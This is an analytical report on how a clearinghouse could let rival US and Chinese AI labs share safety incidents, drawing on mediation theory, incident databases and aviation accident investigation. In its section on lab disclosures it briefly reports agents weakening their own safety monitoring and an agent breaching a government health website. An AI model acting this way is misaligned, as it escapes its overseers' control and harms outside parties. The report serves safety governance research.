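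The check also rejects 36 of the 180 true warnings, and a clearinghouse that discarded them would miss real hazards. It could instead release all rejected warnings marked "unconfirmed". In this example, 20% of rejected warnings are true, the same as the chance that the hazard was real before anyone sent a warning, so members would be no worse informed than before.

### What the theory of mediation adds

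Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that neutrality alone often doesn't make a go-between trustworthy. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig would have had reason to give it even if Britain had been bluffing.

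In Kydd's model, a mediator who cares only about peace has the same problem. The mediator has reason to tell one side that its opponent will fight, whether or not that is true, because the warning encourages a concession and so makes war less likely. That side will believe only a mediator who partly shares its interests and would have told it to stand firm if that were safe.

Clearinghouse staff who cared only about preventing accidents would have a similar incentive to pass on every alarm, since alarms make labs more careful and the staff wouldn't bear the consequences of any delays. One remedy would be to have reviewers from both countries. A Chinese lab might believe a warning more readily if the evidence had been reviewed by a Chinese engineer who didn't want the lab slowed down needlessly.

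Kydd's assumptions only partly fit a clearinghouse. He assumes that the mediator has its own information, which a clearinghouse that only forwards reports would lack. He also assumes that the listener cannot test the mediator's advice, but a lab often can. And in his model one side gains what the other concedes, whereas a safety fix may benefit both.

Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, considers a mediator that tries to build trust by telling each side whether the other is likely to cooperate. If the mediator only wants cooperation, it will vouch for everyone, so nobody has reason to listen. If it favors one side, it will vouch for that side regardless. In a single round, it can be credible only if it would rather see no deal than see either side exploit the other. The published version, Kydd (2006), adds that wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can offset limited bias.

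If the clearinghouse's budget depended on keeping members, its staff would be tempted to assure each lab that all the others were reporting, even if some weren't. A permanent clearinghouse would at least have a reputation to protect, because it would deal with the same labs repeatedly. But its reputation would suffer only if someone discovered the lie, and a lab might never learn what its rival withheld.

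The most encouraging result comes from *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015). In its model, two sides dispute a prize, and each privately knows whether it is strong or weak. In direct talks, a side that admits weakness invites the other to demand more. A mediator can hear both in confidence and sometimes recommend an equal split without revealing that one side is weak. The strong side accepts because its opponent might be strong too. To discourage weak sides from bluffing, the mediator must sometimes end the mediation when both claim to be strong.

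For example, suppose each side has a 50% chance of being strong, war destroys 30% of the prize, and a strong side that fights a weak one takes everything that is left. By the model's equations, the best simple form of direct talks ends in war 20% of the time and the best mediation 12.5%, even though the mediator knows only what the two sides tell it.

Whether a clearinghouse without technical staff would help depends on what the secret is about. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, find that a mediator with no independent information adds nothing when each side's secret concerns its own costs or resolve, because the sides have the same reasons to lie to the mediator as to each other. Hörner and colleagues get a different answer because the secret in their model is military strength, which directly affects what the other side would gain by fighting.

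AI labs have secrets of both kinds. A lab may know whether a common training method is dangerous, which affects every lab that uses it, so confidential reporting might help there. A lab may also know how much it would lose by slowing down. This is closer to Fey and Ramsay's case, and labs would probably give self-serving answers if a clearinghouse asked.

A clearinghouse would also find it hard to walk away. The closest it could come would be to refuse to relay a report from a lab it suspected of bluffing, and staff who cared about safety might not be able to withhold a warning that could be true. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may do no better than direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to quitting.

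The empirical evidence is not encouraging either. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had people play a version of the 2015 game. Players were more honest with the mediator than with each other, but peace was no more frequent, even when a computer mediator followed the optimal strategy. That strategy works only if nearly everyone tells the truth, and small departures from honesty caused many more conflicts. Fey and Ramsay reanalyzed data on disputes between states and found that mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They contrast these mediators with Robert Gates, who in 1990 brought the governments of India and Pakistan American intelligence and the results of war games. An earlier draft of their paper extends the argument to international institutions that rely on members' reports about themselves.

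### Staff who can check

The clearinghouse therefore needs technical staff who can verify reports themselves. The access they need would depend on the report.

A report of a training failure may be the easiest to check. If the sender describes the mistake precisely enough, the staff can try to reproduce it on a small open model, which takes computing power but no access to the sender's systems. This test would miss failures that appear only in very large models.

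To check a report of an incident, the clearinghouse's staff would need the agent's logs, the configuration of its test environment and an interview with the engineers. Logs can be forged, so the staff would also want to run the same model in a copy of that environment, at the lab if necessary. Labs have allowed competitors some access of this kind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. Both companies are American, however, while a Chinese lab would be giving access to foreigners.

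A capability warning is harder, because the sender wants to prove what its model can do without revealing how. Sometimes a challenge would be enough. If a lab said its model could break a cipher in practice, the staff could encrypt a random message with a fresh key and ask the lab to decrypt it. A correct answer would prove the claim without revealing the method. For a model that finds software flaws, the staff could supply a program with flaws known only to them. No comparable test is safe for a claim about building a biological weapon, so experts would have to examine the evidence on the lab's premises and take nothing away.

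These checks test only the reports that labs choose to send. To find what labs withhold, the staff would need each lab's internal safety test records, including unreported ones. Ding recommends pairing public warnings with mandatory evaluation logs, held confidentially by an oversight body or outside evaluator. A voluntary clearinghouse could ask for such logs, but labs with a lot to hide would have more reason than others to refuse.

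## Which AI incident databases and company sharing agreements could it build on?

A clearinghouse could adapt the AI incident reporting form drawn up by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement could be a model for its rules on what members may share and how they may use it. The reports would have to come from somewhere else, because public databases rely mainly on news coverage and the Forum's members are all American.

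### Public databases

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet kept by the researcher Sean McGregor. Anyone can submit a report, and the database asks for doubtful cases too. Human editors review each submission, combine reports of the same event into one numbered incident and classify it with some help from software. McGregor (2026) put the total at 6,173 reports in a May 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. By the end of July, incident numbers had reached 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

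The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* does most of this automatically. Software scans news articles, classifies each event as an incident or only a hazard, and codes it by industry, type of harm, who was harmed and how autonomously the AI acted. In mid-November 2026, the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, nearly twelve times as many as McGregor's database had in July. Part of the difference is that the software includes many events that would teach an engineer nothing about model failures. Its entries for November 10 include the airline Qantas cutting 850 office jobs and Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts.

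Neither total measures how often AI fails. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, says a cluster of new entries from Kosovo appeared because he went looking for them. Of the 148 incidents he and his colleagues added between May and July, 27 involved scams and 25 involved political influence campaigns. Only 11 were in the group most relevant to a clearinghouse, which covers agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

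News coverage also misses much of what happens inside labs, because journalists can report a failure only after someone outside the lab learns of it. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A training run that goes wrong may not affect anyone outside the lab. Some internal failures do become public, such as Incident 1471, in which advice from an agent inside Meta reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it.

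Engineers may learn little even from a widely reported incident. The OECD's entry on the Australian breach records that the agent acted with high autonomy and that the prime minister plans a new regulator, but it omits the agent's instructions and which safeguard failed.

Companies could supply those details but rarely do. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to fear of liability, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a candid written account of harm against the company. He observes that many companies instead collect bug reports, user complaints and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements.

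A clearinghouse could accept reports in that form. For example, the instruction "Check that a simulated test environment has no live internet access" contains the main lesson of Irregular's tests without mentioning a break-in by any model. But readers couldn't judge how serious the original failure was, or whether there had been one.

### The OECD's reporting form

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) aims to give countries a single reporting form. It draws 88 possible criteria from four sources, including McGregor's database and an OECD portal on product recalls. It keeps 29 of them because they either appeared in at least three of the sources or added something essential. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

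Under their definitions, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so most near misses would count as hazards. But Wei and Heim wrote that, as of July 2025, there was still no consensus on what an AI incident is.

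The form is more useful to an official counting harms than to an engineer trying to prevent them. Of the 88 candidate criteria, 17 described the harm and 14 were basic facts such as the date and title, while only 5 covered the system's task and output. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that some users may also want to ask for causes and mitigations, which are the fields a clearinghouse would need most. A clearinghouse would also have to remove identifying fields, such as the exact date and the description of the training data, or make them less specific.

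### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The voluntary agreement that the Forum's six members signed in March 2025 covers three categories of information, which the Frontier Model Forum describes like this:

| Category | What members might share |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards), data poisoning, other adversarial inputs |
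| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, and technical signs of an attempt to access or manipulate a model without permission |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a model acting autonomously |

The third category matches what a clearinghouse would call a capability warning. A report of a misbehaving agent has no category of its own, but it might qualify as a weakness or as evidence of autonomy. Google's training mistake fits the categories less well, because nobody was attacking the model and it had gained no dangerous ability. A clearinghouse that copied the three categories would therefore need to add one for accidents.

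The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. There are nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security:

- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal policies
- monitoring for misuse or odd behavior
- finding weaknesses in the company's own systems

For example, a member could use a shared jailbreak to train its model to refuse similar requests, but not to make the model better at hacking. This rule is hard to enforce because an engineer who learns that a rival's model can do something new can't forget it when she returns to her other work.

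The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has published few details. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum then used shared material to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. Its May brief adds that the sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies.

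Neither document gives the number of reports or an example of a model that became safer, so outsiders must rely on the Forum's own account of the results. Still, the Forum's experience is useful evidence that fierce competitors will exchange sensitive material when the scope is narrow and lawyers have approved the arrangement. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, but it has not said whether any of them might be Chinese.

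### Sharing information about Chinese copying

In April 2026 the Forum began work that makes Chinese participation much less likely. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model without permission. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, while *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank FDD, describes the plan as one the companies announced. FDD adds that Anthropic had accused three Chinese firms of such copying in February and that OpenAI had repeated its accusations against DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee.

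The new work appears to fit the existing agreement, so the members may not have had to change it. The agreement's second category covers unauthorized access to models and information about likely attackers.

The Forum's mandate is to build trusted ways of sharing safety information among companies, governments and others, but it never promised to be neutral between countries. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that he had joined because the public and policymakers would need credible information from the industry. Protecting members from copying is ordinary work for an industry body, and a Chinese association would probably do the same for its own members.

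But a Chinese lab would have little reason to report a failure to an organization where its competitors compare evidence against it. Even if the staff kept the report entirely separate from the copying cases, the lab would have no way of knowing. This seems to rule out the Forum as the neutral party, though its agreement could still serve as a template.

A clearinghouse could avoid the same problem by refusing any report that accuses another member. American labs would keep sending such accusations to the Forum, and would have to show that these contained nothing they had learned from a Chinese lab's report.

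### What Chinese labs promise and publish

Chinese companies have made safety promises similar to those of their American competitors. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The text closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May.

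In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association reissued the commitments with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek was absent from this second round. A reader commenting under the article disputed the significance of this, saying that the second document was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they carried out the first. Elmgren and colleagues also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

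The Association looks like a natural Chinese partner and could introduce a clearinghouse to the right people in Beijing, but as of October 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, so it could not have processed reports. It is a network of existing institutions that launched in Paris in February 2025 to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. Its leaders include a former vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks.

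Chinese firms publish less about risks than American ones. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies in the two countries and found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese firms published detailed information on novel risks involving their products, services or customers. The American Security Project is an advocacy group, and it had an interest in this result because the program behind the review exists to argue that the United States and its partners must win the AI race.

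However, an earlier survey by a group with different aims suggests the same thing. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists public reports on misuse from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but none from DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It lists none from xAI either.

Public reports are incomplete, since a company can tell its government things that it does not tell the public. Outside reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited China's binding rules on incident reporting and content labeling with giving Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some measures. A weak safety record also does not depend on nationality. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to an American company (xAI), a Chinese one (DeepSeek) and a European one (Mistral).

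Some Chinese institutions publish serious technical work. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier risks, followed by tests of Chinese and foreign models. The Alibaba-affiliated paper on ROME also shows that Chinese researchers sometimes describe an agent's misbehavior openly.

### What labs disclose, and what the law makes them report

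American labs became more open about their own models' failures in 2026. The reports in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey mostly described misuse by people such as scammers and state-backed propagandists. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies.

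These disclosures weaken the case for a clearinghouse a little, because a Chinese engineer can read them for free. But they came months after many of the events, and several of the incidents had affected outsiders who might have spoken up anyway. The disclosure of the monitoring cases is more impressive, because they happened inside OpenAI, where outsiders were less likely to reveal them. Nobody outside the labs can tell how many similar cases remain private.

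Governments also require some reports:

| Rule | What a company must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | The most serious safety incidents involving frontier models, normally within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office |
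| China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) | Illegal content or misuse of a model, promptly | The competent authorities |
| China's Deep Synthesis Provisions (2023) | Illegal or harmful synthetic content | The Cyberspace Administration and other departments |

The Chinese rules in the table mainly concern a model's output and what users do with the model, so an agent that escaped from a test environment might not trigger either one. Other Chinese rules on data and cybersecurity add duties. McGregor notes that the Californian and European rules apply only to the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that no infrastructure yet exists to collect, analyze and distribute incident reports at scale. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the many types of incident and create a path toward federal reporting, beginning with voluntary reports.

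California may come closest to producing something a clearinghouse could use. As enacted, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it receives, starting in 2027. Chinese labs will be able to read it. Because California has so few frontier developers, the office will face the same problem as a clearinghouse, which is that readers may be able to work out which company an incident came from.

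Any capability warnings also go to the lab's own government. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Anthropic had promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its standard level, and Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" of certain unmitigated risks. Neither had promised to warn labs in another country.

### Plans for an American sharing center

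Several American proposals would bring the government into the sharing that the Forum now does privately. Their model is the information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, through which companies in one industry, such as banking, already exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security, but FDD reports that in February 2026 a senior cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for creating it.

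In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research ranked possible projects. They put better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI assets, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that the Action Plan's version would serve industries that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. They propose a center for frontier developers, data center operators and security agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI. Companies would report attacks, and the agencies would share intelligence about the attackers. Banerjee and Aarne also want explicit antitrust protection for sharing information about attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoned training data.

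This could work well for American labs, which cannot match a foreign intelligence service on their own, but it would be useless for sharing information with Chinese labs. *AI Integrity* opens with an imagined attack in 2028, in which Chinese operatives poison an American coding model, and no Chinese lab would report its failures to a body whose members include American spy agencies. An American lab that belonged to both the center and the clearinghouse would also worry the clearinghouse's Chinese members, so the clearinghouse's contract should forbid members to pass its reports on.

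McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because companies already cooperate on these incidents, which raise fewer liability problems than accidents do. For a clearinghouse between rivals, starting with accidents seems better, because the suspected attacker in a security incident may be the other side's government, while an accident during training usually has no foreign culprit.

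### What could cross the border

A common vocabulary for describing AI incidents would be the easiest thing to share. The OECD framework lists no Chinese contributors, but it has since moved to a committee that includes both China and the United States. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the committee is turning the framework into a draft standard, ISO/IEC 25870, which sets out the minimum information needed to describe an AI incident. ISO lists the standard as still under development. Participants from more than 35 countries, including the United States and China, attended the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to Indiplomacy (2026).

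China has reasons to adopt the result. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that China's AI standards committee planned to prioritize applicable international standards and seek a leading role in writing new ones. SESEC (2026) describes a Chinese standard for AI risk management that already draws on two international standards. But the Chinese standard also lists "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already agree with, among its core risks. Engineers from the two countries would probably agree more easily on what counts as a sandbox escape than on what counts as harm to society, so a clearinghouse could limit its vocabulary to technical failures.

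Labs in different countries can also use the same testing software. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, a program from Britain's AI Security Institute, for its evaluations. A clearinghouse could attach a small test written for Inspect to a report, so that recipients could check their own models for the same flaw.

Only part of the Forum's agreement would work between American and Chinese labs. Its narrow scope and list of permitted uses could go into a new contract almost unchanged. The category of threats would have to leave out information about suspected attackers, and capabilities of concern would need separate handling because of export controls. Enforcement is the weakest part, since an American lab would struggle to prove that a Chinese competitor had used a shared finding to build a stronger product, and a Chinese lab would have the same trouble with an American one. Until members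 can check for this, they should share only what they could tolerate seeing misused, which probably excludes the Forum's collections of working jailbreaks.

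## How do rival countries share the findings of air accident investigations?

Rival countries share findings under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. It puts the country where an aircraft crashes in charge of the investigation and lets the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft take part. This usually gives foreign experts access to the evidence, but the treaty cannot make a government publish an embarrassing conclusion, as China showed after a crash in 2022 and the Soviet Union showed after it shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. American pilots also have a separate system for mistakes that end harmlessly. They report these mistakes to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before anyone else reads the reports.

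### What Annex 13 requires

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted Annex 13 in 1951. The current text is the thirteenth edition, *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). An amendment, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2026), will change parts of it from November 2028. Some of the rules are only recommendations. Each of the others binds every member country unless that country notifies ICAO that its own practice differs, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains.

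The country where the crash happened must open an investigation, though it may delegate all or part of it to another country. The country where the crash happened also notifies the countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture. Each may appoint an accredited representative, normally an investigator from its own accident agency, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. Representatives may examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, help read the flight recorders and join the discussion of causes. If a country's only connection to the crash is that its citizens died, its expert may visit the scene and receive the final report, but otherwise gets mainly progress updates and facts already cleared for public release.

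In return, representatives may not reveal an investigation's progress or findings without the consent of the country leading it. They may still brief their own governments so that those governments can take safety measures. An American representative who learned in confidence about a cracked part could therefore get American aircraft inspected before the public heard about the crack.

Within 30 days, the country leading the investigation sends a preliminary report to the other countries involved and, for all but small aircraft, to ICAO. Later it sends them a draft of the final report and gives them 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask. It must either work each country's comments into the text or, if that country prefers, append them to the report, so a country that disagrees with the findings can still record its dissent.

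The country in charge of the investigation should publish the final report within twelve months "if possible". If it doesn't, it must publish a statement on each anniversary of the crash. If it publishes neither within a reasonable time, another participating country may ask in writing to release its own statement about safety problems. The annex recommends treating no reply within 30 days as permission, but a refusal still blocks the statement.

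Two further rules encourage people to talk to investigators. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame must be separate. Investigators also keep certain records confidential, including cockpit recordings, witness statements and medical details. Courts and other outsiders can get them only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. The public never hears the cockpit audio, and the final report includes only the parts of a transcript that are necessary for its analysis.

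Annex 13 also covers near misses. It defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and says that serious incidents and accidents differ "only in the result". Countries must investigate serious incidents involving all but small aircraft.

### China Eastern flight 5735

On March 21, 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from about 29,000 feet into a mountain, killing all 132 people on board. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) led the investigation. The United States had a right to take part because American companies had made the aircraft and engines. Its National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) brought advisers from Boeing, the engine maker and the American aviation regulator. NTSB investigators had a reputation as the best in the world at reading damaged flight recorders, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

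American and Chinese investigators worked together closely on China Eastern flight 5735. The damaged voice recorder had reached the NTSB's laboratory in Washington by April 4, according to AIN's *Cockpit Voice Recorder from China Eastern 737 Sent to U.S* (2022). When China issued its 30-day report on April 20, which found nothing abnormal in the aircraft, the crew or the weather, American experts were analyzing both recorders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported. The first download of the cockpit audio was full of stutters and noise. Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, a detailed blog account, describes how NTSB engineers traced the fault to broken connections in the memory unit, straightened its bent pins one at a time and recovered all four channels. Another blog, Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, reports that four American engineers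 and six CAAC staff prepared the recorder report, dated July 1, 2022.

In May 2022, before investigators had finished their work, the Wall Street Journal reported that a person in the cockpit had put the plane into its dive. Its sources were people familiar with American officials' preliminary assessment, according to Fortune (2022). The NTSB told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that it does not comment on investigations led by others and that any information would come from the CAAC. Chinese analysts in the same article called the American reports a smear. The leak doesn't seem to have ended contact between the investigators, since the head of the CAAC's accident division thanked the NTSB for its "great support" in March 2024.

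China's public reporting faded over the same period:

| Step under Annex 13 | Due | What China published |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report | April 2022 | A report that named no cause |
| Final report, if possible | March 2023 | Nothing by early December 2026 |
| First anniversary statement | March 2023 | An update calling the accident "very complicated and extremely rare" |
| Second anniversary statement | March 2024 | An update that again found nothing wrong and named no cause |
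| Third and fourth anniversary statements | March 2025 and March 2026 | Nothing |

The missing anniversary statements seem to break the rules, but the missing final report does not by itself, because the rules qualify that requirement with "if possible". In May 2025 the CAAC refused a Chinese citizen's request for a progress report, arguing that release could endanger national security and social stability.

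Most of what the public now knows came out through American law. A US statute requires the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation when the final report appears or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. On the eve of the second anniversary, the American investigator in charge explained this to the CAAC in an email, *Fwd: China Eastern* (Silva, 2024), which survives in an unofficial online copy of the released files. Silva pointed out that the United States had notified ICAO of differences from the two rules that require the investigating country's consent to such a release. She added that the NTSB would prefer China to release the data itself, as part of a final report.

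A Chinese citizen requested the files in January 2026, and the NTSB released them at the end of April. According to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026), the recorder report shows that engine speeds fell after someone moved the fuel switches, though the report describes only the switches' movement, not a person moving them. Both switches went from "run" to "cutoff" while the plane was cruising. Without the engines, the flight data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet and did not record the rest of the dive.

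The data make a mechanical failure unlikely but do not identify who moved the switches or why, according to the consultant Tony Stanton in Regan's *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*. Another expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the movements of the control wheel suggest a struggle, though the evidence is not conclusive. The cockpit voice recorder had a battery and kept running, so its audio might settle the question, but the NTSB sent the recovered audio to China and kept no copy. US law would have barred the NTSB from releasing the recording anyway, although its *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal* notes that it may release transcripts.

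The engineers shared nearly everything, but sharing broke down when China had to publish a conclusion. This may be partly because of what the conclusion was likely to be. A deliberate act by a Chinese pilot would embarrass the airline and its regulator and leave foreign engineers little to fix, whereas a fault in the aircraft would have concerned every airline that flies 737s and let China blame a foreign manufacturer. A clearinghouse should likewise expect labs to report a flaw in a common tool more readily than a failure of their own management.

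The case also shows that China's secrets were safe in Washington only as long as American law allowed. If labs want their reports to stay private, no government agency subject to disclosure laws should hold copies. The audio stayed secret because only China had it, but that also means nobody else can check what China eventually says about it. A clearinghouse that destroys its records similarly protects secrecy but makes later claims about those records harder to check.

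Thormodsson writes in *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* that recent accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference have raised doubts about whether investigations could proceed independently. One remedy in ICAO's 2026 amendment is for the country in charge to hand such an investigation to another country. Delegation remains voluntary, however, so a government that wants to conceal an accident's cause can decline. The amendment also clarifies investigators' right to all evidence without delay, according to ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*.

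### Korean Air Lines flight 007

The Soviet Union went further than China by hiding a plane's flight recorders. On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed hundreds of miles off course on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officials claimed the plane had been on an American spying mission.

ICAO investigated that autumn without the recorders. Its team thought a navigation error was likely but could only offer hypotheses about which one. Soviet divers had found both recorders within weeks. Internal memoranda that Russia released in 1992 show that the defense minister and the head of the KGB advised keeping the recorders secret, partly because the tapes would support the Western account of the interception.

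The recorders stayed hidden until 1992, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged them after the collapse of the Soviet Union. In January 1993 Russia gave the tapes to ICAO, which had them read in Paris. ICAO reopened its inquiry and reported within months. The aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading since shortly after takeoff, most likely because the crew had left the autopilot in the wrong mode or engaged the navigation system too late. The crew did not notice for more than five hours, and nothing in the cockpit conversation suggested that they knew a fighter was behind them.

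ICAO worked well here as a neutral analyst of the evidence, since neither Russia nor the United States had to accept the findings of the other's laboratory. But it could do this only after a new Russian government had decided that the truth would mostly embarrass its predecessor. An AI clearinghouse could be equally competent and still have to wait as long for a lab to hand over its logs.

The countries still cooperated in some ways during the ten-year delay. By 1986 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had set up direct communications between their air traffic control centers around the North Pacific, so that controllers could warn one another about a stray airliner. They did this while still disputing who was at fault in 1983, which is encouraging for a body that would collect lessons and leave others to assign blame.

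### Why American pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood their approach clearance, descended too early and hit a ridge. The crash killed 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance at the same airport and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

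The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a program that invited pilots to report such mistakes. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, and many pilots did not trust it with reports of their own errors. The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the system, because NASA knew aviation and had no power over anyone's license. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 with funding from the FAA.

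A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. NASA analysts read the report within a few days to check for urgent hazards, and can phone the reporter if anything is unclear. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, so the strip is the reporter's only proof of having filed.

The analysts also remove or blur anything else that could identify the person. In the public database, a date becomes a month and a time of day becomes a six-hour block. An airline usually becomes "air carrier", and "ZZZ" often replaces an airport's code. The aircraft type generally stays, because the lesson may depend on it. NASA then destroys the original report, so it has to ask the reporter any questions beforehand. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The AI clearinghouse described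 earlier would keep a lab's name a little longer than NASA keeps a reporter's, so that it could forward questions from recipients.

Two FAA rules make reporting worthwhile. One forbids the agency to use these reports in enforcement, except for reports about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. The other waives the penalty for some violations that the FAA discovers in another way. To qualify, a pilot must meet four conditions:

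- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

The FAA may still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license. So a pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude has a selfish reason to report it that evening, before knowing whether a controller noticed. This is a better incentive than secrecy alone, which only makes reporting less risky.

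NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in all. The reports are useful for spotting hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are, because pilots are more likely to report mistakes for which they could lose their licenses. NASA's program is only part of the American system. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programs that the FAA maintains for different groups of aviation workers.

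### How much of this would carry over to AI

Plane crashes are harder to hide than failures inside AI labs. The Soviet Union could conceal flight 007's recorders, but not the loss of the plane. When a model misbehaves in training, the lab can conceal both the evidence and the incident itself. Aviation officials can sometimes estimate how many incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, partly because air traffic staff and others also filed reports. Nobody could calculate such a figure for failures inside AI labs, because often only the lab knows about them.

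The roles in Annex 13 fit some AI incidents well. In the OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian health website, Australia was in effect the country where the crash happened, and the United States was the country of design and operation. The annex requires the country of registration or operation to notify the country where a serious incident occurred if that country is unaware of it. A similar rule for AI might have spared Australia its wait of about three months, but it would need to bind developers, since they usually know about an incident before any government does.

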